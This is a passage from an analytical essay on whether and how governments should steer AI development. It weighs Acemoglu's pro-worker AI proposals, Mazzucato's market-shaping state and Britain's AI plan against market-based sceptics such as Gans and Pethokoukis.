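Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation. They cite "anecdotal evidence" that developers concentrate on automation, and they call their view that firms are not adopting pro-worker tools an "informal assessment". In the Brookings version of their abstract, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In the working-paper version, they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better. Acemoglu was less guarded at the launch, where he told the audience that creating new tasks "is not the direction that AI is going", according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

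Some explanations involve no market failure. Pro-worker tools may be less profitable, or not yet feasible. Firms may also expect such tools to be made obsolete within a few years by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that these explanations are sufficient.

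Their best-supported alternative concerns rents, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example, the worker who earned £100 a day had a rent of £15. If that worker had earned £120, the employer would have gained from any machine that cost less than £120 a day. Firms therefore gain most from automating the jobs in which workers have won the largest share of the profits. They may even choose a machine that makes the business less productive, as long as managers and shareholders end up with more.

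Acemoglu and Restrepo (2026), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, found evidence that firms direct automation towards high-rent tasks and that this hurts workers' earnings. This part of the argument is empirical, but the data cover older kinds of automation, and AI may not follow the same pattern.

Managers may also automate to weaken a trade union. The evidence is that firms close unionised plants and move the work to non-union ones, which shows that some managers try to avoid unions, but not that they choose AI tools for that reason. Surveillance can also give employers more power over workers, because an employer who can watch every movement has less need to motivate people with good pay. The call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI to analyse video from its workers' homes in Colombia and send managers screenshots when someone ate at their desk or looked at a phone.

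AI developers respond to what their customers want, so if employers prefer to cut labour costs, developers build tools for that. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that the market might correct this, since competitors could profit from building neglected tools, but they expect path dependence to get in the way. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and a tool that made employees harder to replace might compete with their main products. Start-ups often build on these companies' platforms or hope to be bought by them, so they have reason to develop the same kind of product. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

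This account of path dependence is plausible but includes no measurements. Without them, nobody can tell whether a few years of subsidy would permanently redirect AI research or the subsidy would have to continue indefinitely.

### The pursuit of AGI

Acemoglu and colleagues also "suspect" that an ideology shapes AI development. They argue that AI researchers have tried since the field began to build machines that can outthink people at every cognitive task, and that many now regard AGI as the highest achievement possible. If companies, researchers and funding agencies all share that ambition, they will neglect tools that need a skilled human user, even where such tools would be profitable. In The Humanist Review, Acemoglu adds that technology leaders tend to underestimate human skills. In a later essay, published in French as *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle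 générale* (2026), he blames part of the public anxiety about AI on leading companies' obsession with AGI.

Acemoglu's criticism now extends beyond jobs. In a post reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he asks whether AI laboratories are creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He argues that intelligence in general is well adapted to its environment, and that people should not confuse it with pursuing goals autonomously, which even insects can do.

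OpenAI and several other companies state in their founding documents that they want to build AGI, but that does not show that ideology is the reason they invest in it. A company that cared only about money might make the same investment if it expected machines that could do most work to be immensely profitable. The two explanations would call for different remedies, because taxes and subsidies can change what is profitable but may have little effect on researchers who want to build AGI for its own sake. Acemoglu said at the launch that government could not steer AI alone and that researchers in the industry would have to change their priorities.

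### The historical argument in *Power and Progress*

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson look for the same problem in the past thousand years. They argue that new technology has made ordinary people better off mainly when it created work for them and when they had enough power to claim part of the gains.

In late eighteenth-century Britain, the spinning jenny and the water frame made yarn much cheaper. Acemoglu points out on the podcast Social Science Bites that handloom weavers did well at first, because somebody had to weave the extra yarn. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The mills mainly hired children and unmarried women, at low pay and in dangerous conditions. Wages eventually rose as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created more skilled work. Acemoglu and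 Johnson also credit the legal protection of trade unions and the extension of the vote to more men.

Acemoglu and Johnson give a similar account of electricity in the United States. Gans quotes them on how engineers and managers reorganised factories around electrical machines, which created new tasks such as welding and specialised machine operation. But workers did not share widely in the gains until after the Second World War, when unions were strong. In the 1970s and 1980s politics turned against unions, and the growth in new jobs slowed. Acemoglu and Johnson add that firms in countries with stronger labour institutions chose different technologies and remained competitive. Gans finds this "a compelling case against the inevitability of these things".

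In both episodes, new tasks and stronger workers' institutions arrived at roughly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The economic historian Robert Allen explains the British delay without relying on institutions. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), he argues that the new machines first raised demand for capital, which raised profits, and that investment from those profits later allowed wages to catch up. If Allen is right, wages might have recovered even without the reforms.

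The economics writer Noah Smith is more critical. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, he writes that the book's examples do not support its story of out-of-touch technologists who invent the wrong things and hurt workers. He also objects to its broad definition of power, which includes persuasion in an open democracy. Gans disputes the book's view of AI with one of its own examples, in which AI experts thought it was time to stop training radiologists, but demand for radiologists rose after 2016. Gans takes this as a sign that employers do not automate as hastily as Acemoglu and Johnson fear.

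It is also hard to know what the alternative would have been. When the presenter of Social Science Bites could imagine only a slower introduction of mechanical looms, Acemoglu replied that the better question was whether people could also have done other things with the technology. We can learn from history that weavers suffered, but not whether a loom that kept them well paid was possible.

### Nine policies

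Acemoglu and colleagues' first and most developed proposal is to begin with health care and education. These sectors made up about 24 per cent of American GDP in 2023 (18 per cent for health care and 6 per cent for education), and both depend on trained people making decisions about individual patients or pupils. Government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care, or 43 per cent. The public also pays for 92 per cent of spending on schools and 39 per cent on higher education. Because the government buys so much, it can specify what it wants, for example by paying for care from nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

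Acemoglu and colleagues call the public the "majority stakeholder" in both sectors, which is true of schools but not quite of health care. As a precedent, they cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. About 10 per cent of hospitals had them beforehand, and nearly all did within a decade. The law shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the government can change the kind of technology that developers design.

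The second proposal would give the government the AI experts it needs to use this purchasing power well. The third would direct research grants to designing AI that works well with people, which is a technical problem because some combinations of person and AI perform worse than either alone. Federal AI research funding was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, and Acemoglu and colleagues think that is enough to make a difference. But they note that industry hired nearly 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. The fourth proposal would award some public money through competitive prizes, so that officials do not have to choose the winning design in advance.

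The next four would change private incentives. The government would tax hiring and training on the same terms as equipment and software, enforce competition law more strictly against dominant AI companies, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and strengthen people's rights over the work and expertise that developers use as training data. In his Humanist Review essay, Acemoglu also recommends subsidised demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising and a market for high-quality data from experts.

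The ninth proposal is to loosen occupational licensing so that nurses or junior electricians with good AI tools can do more advanced work. This would help many workers use their skills, but it conflicts with the interests of those whom licences protect. A careless reform, such as dropping the federal certificate for aircraft mechanics, could make both the Automator and the Assistant more profitable.

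### What developers could build instead

Economists can recommend a different direction, but someone has to work out what engineers should build. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), by the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, sets out a tentative research programme for doing that. They reject what they see as Silicon Valley's technological determinism, the belief that AI has an internal logic that favours automation, and draw on an older tradition of research into how people and computers work together.

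Their first proposal is for "white-box" agents. Developers usually judge an AI agent by its final output, and the steps behind it may be hidden or unlike those a person would take. A white-box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it worked, so a user could correct a step or take over. A lawyer, for instance, could reject one weak precedent without having to accept or discard the whole brief.

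Unger and Narayanan illustrate the difference with a thought experiment about programming. Coding agents write source code, which engineers can read and change. If open-source software had never existed, developers might have trained the agents to produce finished programs directly, which only a computer can read. Unger and Narayanan think engineers would have found such agents dystopian, because the agents would have replaced them instead of extending their abilities. The choice of output format could therefore affect the role left for a person, although readable code alone does not guarantee that a company will keep its engineers.

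They also want agents that respond quickly enough for a real exchange. A person who has to wait 20 minutes for each answer can only delegate work to the agent, so developers who want collaboration would have to treat speed as part of the design.

White-box agents require records of both how people do their work and the results. Programmers have published huge numbers of such records in online code repositories, but lawyers, doctors and many scientists have not. Companies such as Mercor now collect this material, and Meta has planned to record its own employees' keystrokes to train AI. Unger and Narayanan point out that companies often gather these records to automate the work. A company could use the same data to train an agent that assists lawyers or one that replaces them, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues want workers to have more control over it. If workers could refuse to supply the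 records, or charge for them, both kinds of agent would become more expensive to build.

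## Mazzucato's case for public investment that shapes markets

A tool like Unger and Narayanan's white-box agent needs funding before anyone knows whether it will sell. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mazzucato argued that public agencies paid for the riskiest early work behind many well-known products and that private investors arrived later. She repeats some of her examples in *Resisting digital feudalism* (2025), an essay on PubAffairs Bruxelles. Google depends on the internet, which the American defence research agency DARPA funded, and Uber depends on GPS, which the US Navy funded. Mazzucato concludes that a state that takes such risks may set goals for the technology and claim a share of the returns.

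Her later books extend the argument. *The Value of Everything* presents the state as a creator of value, and *Mission Economy* calls for it to set ambitious public goals. In *The Big Con*, she and Rosie Collington argue that consultants and outsourcing have drained the state's expertise. *The Common Good Economy* (2026) combines these ideas into five principles for economic policy, including a clear public purpose and a fair division of rewards.

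Mazzucato contrasts market shaping with market fixing, in which a government waits for a failure such as pollution and then corrects it. She argues that governments already help make markets through laws, patents, purchases and research funding, so they should decide what they want from those markets. She also prefers predistribution, which means settling who will gain before the profits arrive, so that less depends on taxing them afterwards.

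### Public money in the history of AI

Governments have paid for AI research from the beginning. The US Office of Naval Research funded the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. In 1971 DARPA, then called ARPA, started a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. Its goal was a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met the target in 1976. In 2003 DARPA began to fund a software assistant at SRI, the former Stanford Research Institute. SRI turned part of that work into a company, Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. In Canada, the partly government-funded research institute CIFAR began supporting a neural-network research group under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, when few others were interested in the approach.

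Mazzucato (2026), in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, an excerpt from her latest book, concentrates on speech recognition. She writes that agencies like DARPA "actively shaped the direction and pace of innovation", and that the 1970s programme led to near-human recognition of 1,000 words. "Near-human" overstates the result, because the programme's Harpy system could handle only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar. But officials did more than fund the research. They chose the problem and a measurable target, and then let several laboratories try different methods.

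Still, an agency can fund research without deciding what people eventually do with it. Apple decided what Siri would become. Nvidia developed graphics chips mainly for video games, and they were later used to train neural networks. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone accept that large private companies now dominate the direction of AI. DARPA's early money therefore gave the public little say over AI fifty years later. Mazzucato could reply that governments never asked for a say, which is why she wants them to attach conditions to future funding.

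She has better evidence where a public decision changed what other people could build. Mazzucato and Gernone point to the internet's "end-to-end" design, which DARPA helped to coordinate. The network only delivers data, and the computers at either end determine what to do with it, so an inventor can launch a new service without asking the network's owner. Similarly, the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until President Clinton ended the practice in 2000, which allowed companies to develop many new navigation and logistics services that the government had not planned.

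For contrast, Mazzucato and Gernone describe the American telephone network, which the government regulated but left to a private monopoly. In 1955 AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to ban a device that reduced noise on telephone receivers. Mazzucato and Gernone use the case to suggest that a privately developed internet would have been less open. But a public agency imposed the ban at the request of the company it was supposed to regulate, so the example also supports people who doubt that a more active state would serve the public.

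### Rents from attention and cloud computing

In Mazzucato's writing on AI, a rent is income that a company earns by controlling access to something other people need, rather than by producing something useful. Her main example is what she and her colleagues call algorithmic attention rents. A search engine or online shop first attracts users by showing them the most useful results. Once sellers and publishers cannot reach customers any other way, the platform can charge them for prominence and rank paid results above better ones. The platform then earns more from both groups, while sellers pay more and users find worse information.

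Mazzucato expects that AI companies could do the same. In *Resisting digital feudalism*, she suggests they might charge people for privacy, safety or freedom from advertising, or make small businesses pay to appear in an AI system's answers at all. An assistant designed to earn money this way would differ from one designed to give the best answer, even if both used the same model. This argument is about the direction of technology but has little to do with whether AI replaces workers.

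The other source of rents is computing power. Mazzucato points out that even a free AI model needs computing power to run, usually from another company's cloud service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled 67 per cent of the cloud market in early 2025, according to *Governing AI for the public interest* (2025), published in The Jordan Times. The three companies can therefore profit from rival developers, who have less freedom to build something that would hurt their cloud providers' business.

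This is a forecast based on how older platforms behaved, and Mazzucato notes one development that could weaken it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading models with much less computing power. If good models become cheap to train and run, controlling data centres will be worth less. But controlling users' attention could be worth as much as before, because people would still rely on a few assistants to choose what they see.

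Her first remedy for attention rents is disclosure. She wants governments to make platforms report how their algorithms allocate attention, much as companies report their effects on the climate. AI developers would also have to reveal more about their training data, safeguards and advertising. Disclosure would let regulators and customers see when a company was selling prominence, though it would not by itself stop the company from doing so.

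### What each instrument would change

A mission is a public goal with a checkable result and usually a deadline, but no prescribed method. One mission of a commission Mazzucato co-chaired in the London borough of Camden was for everyone there to have access to affordable food by 2030. In AI, a mission would mainly change which problems developers work on. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report for the British think tank IPPR, found that 85 per cent of AI applications aim to improve general processes and only 15 per cent address a specific problem in a particular sector. In health care, they found plenty of AI for treatment and administration but little incentive to use it for prevention. A government that promised to halve strokes by a certain year, and paid for progress, would give developers a reason to work on predicting who is at risk instead of building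 another tool for booking appointments.

Public procurement affects the product more directly because the state, as the customer, writes the specification. A health service could buy a system that explains its reasoning to a nurse, or one that lets it employ fewer nurses. The state can also be the first customer for a product that has no private market yet. But officials may know too little to write a good specification, and a successful supplier may become hard to replace.

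Governments can also attach conditions to grants, loans and contracts. Mazzucato's example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered American semiconductor manufacturers about $53 billion in incentives. Companies could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks. Those with projects of more than $150 million had to plan for workers' childcare and share profits above a set threshold with the government. She thinks the Act should have gone further, for example by requiring workers' representatives on company boards.

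Most of these conditions affect who benefits from a chip factory but barely affect the chips it makes. A condition would change what an AI developer builds only if it applied to the product. Mazzucato and Gernone want conditions that make large technology companies more open and transparent. For example, a government could require a developer to publish its model or let users move their data to a competitor. Either condition would make it harder to design a product that locks customers in.

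Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame rules and planning requirements for holding back growth, object that such conditions discourage investment. Mazzucato concedes that too many conditions can stifle entrepreneurs, but replies that every contract has terms and that some requirements push firms to innovate. She gives no test for how many is too many. The limit probably depends on the firm's alternatives, because a start-up that cannot raise money elsewhere will accept terms that a company like Google would refuse.

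Public equity gives the state part ownership of a company, while a royalty pays the state whenever the company sells or licenses what public money helped to invent. Both would give taxpayers a share of the gains, but neither necessarily changes the product. Equity can do so if it carries votes, or if the government reinvests the proceeds in work that private investors neglect. Equity also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of a platform earns more when the platform extracts more from its users.

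Finally, the state can own computing facilities and data, and decide who uses them. A research group with free access to a public supercomputer can build a model that would never earn back the cost of renting the machine. Public data can have a similar effect, since developers tend to work on problems they have data for. But if the state gives everyone equal access regardless of what they intend to build, it mainly speeds up AI development. To change the direction of AI as well, the state has to favour some uses over others.

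### The dispute over Britain's AI plan

The British government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, promising to "shape the application of AI within a modern social market economy". It wanted to increase publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030 and to use AI throughout public services, partly to cut costs by automating tasks. Technology companies committed £14 billion.

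Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, attacked the plan a few weeks later in *Governing AI for the public interest*. They argued that it spent billions of pounds without clear objectives and that governments usually give technology companies generous deals with no conditions. They warned that public money and control over public data could go to the largest foreign cloud companies, and cited the National Health Service's contract with the American data company Palantir as an example of a deal to avoid. They also questioned the appointment of Microsoft's UK chief executive to chair the government's industrial strategy council.

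They also worried that the growth might never come. Forecasts differed by a factor of about 20. Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by at most 0.07 per cent a year over the next decade, while the economist Philippe Aghion expected 1.3 per cent. If Acemoglu was right, Britain could be left with a larger deficit and with essential infrastructure under foreign control.

Mazzucato and Valletti wanted the state to be an "investor of first resort" for smaller British companies, to require audits of algorithms and to build public AI infrastructure. A windfall tax on AI platforms, which profit from data they take from the internet, would help pay for open-source AI. They even suggested considering whether to reverse Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind.

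Shearer and Davies made a similar criticism in the journal Renewal. They acknowledged that the plan gave the state an important role in shaping technology, but found it "either blind or resigned" to the market power of a few firms. The plan contained 50 actions and a measurable target for computing power, and Powell and Jung credit it with some specific missions, so the charge that it had no clear objectives is too strong. But the target of twenty times as much computing power sets a quantity of AI without specifying what people should use it for.

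Since then, the UK government has adopted several instruments Mazzucato recommends. According to its update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), it had completed 38 of the 50 actions by January 2026. It had opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, committed more than £100 million to a National Data Library and set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The unit also gave £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium that is creating data for drug discovery. That grant could influence the direction of AI because it makes one particular use easier.

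In June 2026 the government announced a further £1.1 billion for computing capacity and chip design. *UK launches $1.5 billion AI plan focused on supercomputing, chip development* (The News International, 2026) describes this as an attempt to make the country a leader in AI infrastructure. Andy Burnham's government, which took office later that year, continued the policy. Its October Budget added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund and provided £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Like a mission, the laboratory has a defined public purpose, but it will also rely on up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

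The government has also become an early customer. In August it opened competitions for AI companies to work on four problems, including health service productivity and the security of AI agents. The scheme offers some firms payment in advance so that small companies without cash reserves can compete, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The health competition covers both software that automates workflows and software that helps staff make decisions, so it could produce either kind of tool that Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish.

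By December the scheme had grown to £180 million, and the government had awarded its first two contracts, worth £5.1 million together. Arondite, a defence company, will build software that lets the armed forces switch AI models without rebuilding the underlying systems. Doubleword will run openly available models on British infrastructure and try to halve the cost of their output. Both contracts should reduce dependence on a single supplier, so the buyer's requirements are affecting what these two companies build. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) also confirms that winners keep the intellectual property, which may help them grow but gives the public no royalty on inventions it paid to develop.

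The British government now also buys stakes in companies, on a small scale. In November the UK Sovereign AI Fund and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a chip designer, in a funding round of more than £500 million. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the company's value at over £5 billion. At that valuation, even £20 million, the largest investment the fund advertises, would buy less than 0.4 per cent of the company. A stake of that size might earn a return for taxpayers but could hardly determine what Fractile designs.

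Powell and Jung judged in April 2026 that British and European governments had been far more ambitious about growing their AI industries than about shaping them. They described many of the projects meant to show AI's public benefits as small, such as a tool that converts text to British spelling. The later contracts and investments are more substantial, but most aim to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology. In November the fund also backed Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). The state is therefore steering some AI development, but more towards security and domestic ownership than towards Mazzucato's wider social goals.

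### Failed bets and favoured companies

Critics of this kind of policy often mention Solyndra, an American solar panel manufacturer. In 2009 the US Department of Energy backed a loan of about $500 million to Solyndra and one of $465 million to Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later. Tesla repaid its loan early, in 2013, but the government received no share of the increase in the company's value.

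Mazzucato replies that any investor in risky companies expects failures and pays for them out of the successes. The government bore Solyndra's losses without arranging to profit from Tesla. By her account, its agreement with Tesla entitled it to three million shares only if the company failed, when the shares would have been worth little. She would have reversed the condition so that the government received shares if Tesla succeeded.

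To cover a $500 million loss, the government would have needed about $167 from each of three million shares, so the result would have depended on when it sold them. Asking for shares might also have put off the best applicants, because a company that expects to succeed has good reason to avoid a lender who wants part of its future value, as long as it can borrow elsewhere. In 2009, soon after the financial crisis, many companies could not. Mazzucato's comparison shows that the government accepted a poor bargain with Tesla, but two loans are too few to show that officials generally choose companies well.

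A government that expects failures also needs to be able to stop funding them. Private investors lose their own money if they wait too long, whereas ministers may prefer to keep funding a failing company until after an election. Public ownership could make this worse by giving the government a financial reason to protect the company as well as a political one.

Companies may also capture the policy by using their influence over officials to direct public money to themselves. Mazzucato's complaint about the Microsoft executive was about this risk. To reduce it, she proposes transparency, conditions that the government agrees with companies in advance, and rebuilding the state's own expertise so that officials do not have to rely on the companies they deal with. Britain has made some progress on expertise. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom used to work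 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

These answers assume that a government is willing to impose such conditions. A review of *The Common Good Economy* (2026) in the Stanford Social Innovation Review praises the book's practical examples but complains that Mazzucato says little about why governments so rarely use her instruments. The reviewer names lobbying, the movement of people between jobs in government and finance, and the power that comes with ownership. Mazzucato acknowledges that powerful interests will resist, but the reviewer finds no detailed account of how to overcome them. A company could also adopt the language of common purpose and change nothing, a danger Mazzucato calls "common good washing".

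A programme meant to favour domestic companies can still end up supporting foreign-owned ones. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom of information requests to show that more than a third of the companies backed by the British government's flagship AI fund were American-owned. Such companies may still do useful work for Britain, employ people and pay taxes there. But if the government wants to keep ownership and returns in the country, its support needs to come with conditions on who owns the companies, including when they are later sold.

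### Where Mazzucato and Acemoglu part

Mazzucato and Acemoglu agree that innovation has a direction and that private profit is a poor guide to it, but they disagree about what governments are good at. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu distinguishes his approach from both older industrial policy, in which officials judge which industries are promising, and Mazzucato's claim that the state can innovate as well as private companies can. He would have firms and scientists do the experimenting and the government correct distortions.

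Suppose Acemoglu and Mazzucato both wanted more AI for preventing disease. Acemoglu would subsidise preventive projects generally, enough to offset the higher markups on cures. Mazzucato would have the government choose a goal, such as fewer strokes, then fund laboratories, open up health data, buy the tools that worked and keep a share of the returns. Acemoglu's method depends on measuring the distortion correctly, which is hard, as the error in his own calculation for robots shows, while Mazzucato's depends on choosing a good goal and noticing when a project is failing.

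A general subsidy may also achieve little if a new technology needs several things at once. A developer of preventive AI might need patient records, a hospital willing to test the product and a health service that pays for prevention. If all three are missing, a research subsidy solves only part of the problem, and somebody has to coordinate the rest. Mazzucato's approach is stronger in such cases, while Acemoglu's is safer where companies already have workable alternatives and the main problem is that prices favour the wrong one.

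Acemoglu cites evidence that American defence contracts produce more successful innovations when they leave researchers free to propose new areas than when they follow the traditional model. This counts against missions in which officials dictate the technology, but less against the kind Mazzucato recommends, in which officials set the problem and leave the method open. Acemoglu's own proposals also include public purchasing and prizes, so the two economists overlap in practice.

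Mazzucato and Acemoglu differ more in which outcomes they want to change. Mazzucato shares some of Acemoglu's concern for workers, but she writes more about who owns the technology and who collects the rents. For example, a publicly owned AI system that cut hospital waiting lists by replacing clerical staff could meet her demands for a public purpose and a public return, and still be the kind of automation that Acemoglu thinks markets already produce too much of.

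## The case for leaving AI's direction to the market

Acemoglu and Mazzucato disagree about what governments do well, but both assume that someone can tell a better direction for AI from a worse one. Sceptics doubt this. They argue that officials cannot know in advance which tools will help workers, and may protect established interests or block useful inventions. Many sceptics still accept that technology responds to incentives, and some would also like workers to receive more of the gains.

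### When a skill stops being scarce

In *WTF is pro-worker AI* (2026), Gans first questions Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker AI as AI that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns high pay partly because few people have it, as Autor has argued elsewhere, so a tool that gives many more people the same ability tends to lower that pay.

Suppose ten experts earn £100 a day and 90 other workers earn £40, a total of £4,600. A new tool then lets all 100 do the expert work, and competition brings everyone's pay to £60. Experts no longer earn more than the others, but total pay rises to £6,000. If pay had settled at £45 instead, the 90 would still be better off, but the total would have fallen to £4,500. Gans accepts that this second outcome is possible and compares it to how competition can reduce an industry's total profits.

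Gans's main example is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and mass schooling took away their advantage. Schooling levels expertise, so by the test that Acemoglu and colleagues apply to AI, schooling's effect on workers would be mixed. Gans doubts that they or anyone else would call it something other than good for workers.

Supporters of steering have a partial answer. A skill can spread and still pay more if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues regard only new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. They call expertise-levelling tools ambiguous and do not propose to discourage them. Also, a person who learns to read can take that skill to any employer, whereas a worker who depends on a company's software loses the ability if the company withdraws the software or raises its price.

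Still, Gans's example shows that the price of expertise is a poor measure of how workers are doing. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), a shorter summary, defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". This definition avoids the tension, but a technology could meet it by making a skill harder to acquire.

The criticism weakens some policies more than others. A prize for pro-worker AI needs a definition that identifies which tools qualify, and Gans has shown that the proposed definition may not. Taxing labour and software equally doesn't require classifying any tool. Tadepalli divides the nine proposals in roughly this way. He thinks public purchasing, research grants and prizes cannot work because they try to change the technology itself, but he finds tax reform, competition law and a voice for workers coherent because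 they change incentives.

### How a 10 per cent gain can add or destroy jobs

Even with a perfect definition, officials would have to predict a tool's effects. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a tool that automates nothing but lets each worker produce 10 per cent more per hour. Whether a firm using the tool needs more or fewer workers depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

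Suppose that 100 workers each earn £100 a day and make ten units of a product. Labour is the only cost, so each unit costs £10, and competition keeps the price at that level. With the tool, each worker makes 11 units. The cost and the price fall to £9.09, and wages stay the same. If the elasticity of demand is e, the number of workers that firms need becomes

workers = 100 × 1.1^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Workers needed |
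|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 1,049 | 95 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 110 |

The same tool adds ten jobs in one market and removes five or nine in others. Below an elasticity of 1, customers don't buy enough extra units to keep everyone busy. (Klinova and Korinek say that firms with fixed sales need 10 per cent fewer workers, but the exact figure is 9.1 per cent.)

The result also depends on how much of the saving firms pass on to customers. If they kept half of it as profit, the price would fall only to about £9.55. With an elasticity of 2, sales would then rise by slightly less than 10 per cent, and firms would need slightly fewer than 100 workers. Weak competition, which lets firms keep more of the saving, can therefore stop a tool from creating jobs.

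Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to farming. Fertiliser raises harvests without automating any farm worker's task, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Automation can increase employment if lower prices attract enough new customers.

The effect can also come from another industry. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and kept hiring tellers. Tadepalli, drawing on an essay by David Oks, adds that the number of tellers fell later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and people stopped visiting branches. Nobody designed the iPhone to imitate a bank teller, and it would easily have passed a test for technologies that expand people's abilities.

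James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tells the first half of that story in AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026). He adds that spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and that railways put canal boatmen out of work but created jobs managing large companies. He concludes that a government that designs technology around existing jobs may prevent new ones from appearing. He also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. A programmer, a hospital manager and a nurse each know something about a tool that government officials don't.

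The second half of the story strengthens his argument about prediction, because a forecaster in 1995 would probably have missed the effect of mobile phones on bank tellers. But it also weakens the case for his optimism. If the effects of technology are that hard to foresee, nobody can promise that new jobs will replace the old ones.

### What officials would need to know

Klinova and Korinek instead conclude from their own example that developers should estimate a tool's effects before building it. They suggest asking which workers the tool would displace and where those workers live, whom it would employ, whether lower prices would attract more customers, and what would happen to suppliers and competitors.

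Klinova and Korinek expect driverless grocery vans to take work from couriers but lead shops to hire more people to pack orders. The packing jobs would need similar skills, and there might be more of them if many households stopped doing their own shopping. Customer service chatbots look worse. They displace workers in the United States, India and the Philippines, while the new jobs mostly require a degree and are probably fewer. Klinova and Korinek don't claim precise numbers, but a government could reasonably treat the two products differently on this evidence. A government would find it harder to make this kind of judgment about a general-purpose model that thousands of companies use in different ways.

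Officials also know more when the state is the employer. Tadepalli points out that the American patent office's search tool helps examiners only if the office doesn't use the time saved to employ fewer of them. He is right that a grant-maker couldn't tell whether the office would do so by inspecting the software, but the patent office itself decides how many examiners to hire. A public hospital or school can likewise buy a tool and decide how to use the time it saves, although a later government may decide differently.

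For the rest of the economy, the best reply to Pethokoukis is that the government already influences AI's direction. Taxes, research grants and licensing rules have tilted the market towards some tools, so leaving AI to the market would not remove the government's influence.

That reply supports removing an existing bias more than adding a new one. A sceptic could agree to tax labour and software equally and still object to prizes for tools that officials hope will help workers. Equal tax treatment requires evidence about tax rates, but no forecast of what a particular tool will do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have proposed it since 2023, according to a Project Syndicate commentary reprinted in the Dhaka Courier.

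### Automation for one worker, opportunity for others

Gans and his University of Toronto colleagues Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb go further and defend automation itself. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), they argue that automating a task can improve the prospects of many workers who do not currently perform it.

In many jobs one task is much harder than the others, and only people who can do it get the job. If a machine takes over that task, those people lose the extra pay their rare skill earned, but anyone who can do the remaining tasks can now compete for the work. Automating the hard task therefore also makes newcomers more capable, so a developer who sets out to match human performance may reduce inequality without intending to.

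Satellite navigation, which made ride-hailing possible, is the clearest example. The American figures for 2000 and 2018, which Acemoglu and colleagues use to show what existing drivers lost, also support the Toronto argument. The number of drivers grew by much more than their relative pay fell, so drivers' total earnings, relative to the average wage, were about 2.2 times as high in 2018 as in 2000. Some of the newcomers gave up other jobs, so they gained less than this increase suggests.

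Acemoglu and colleagues accept that newcomers gained. The disagreement matters more for the Aviation Maintenance Automator, their example of a tool that harms workers. It automates fault diagnosis and opens aircraft maintenance to people with no training, which is what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe. Its overall effect on workers depends on how many people get better jobs and how far technicians' pay falls.

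The strength of the Toronto argument also depends on what the machine leaves for people to do. Ride-hailing drivers still had to drive, which not everyone can do and computers could not yet do. The Automator leaves its wearer only simple manual work. Almost anyone could do that, so competition would push the pay towards that of other unskilled work. The argument is strongest when AI takes over the one task that keeps people from entering an occupation and leaves them several other useful tasks.

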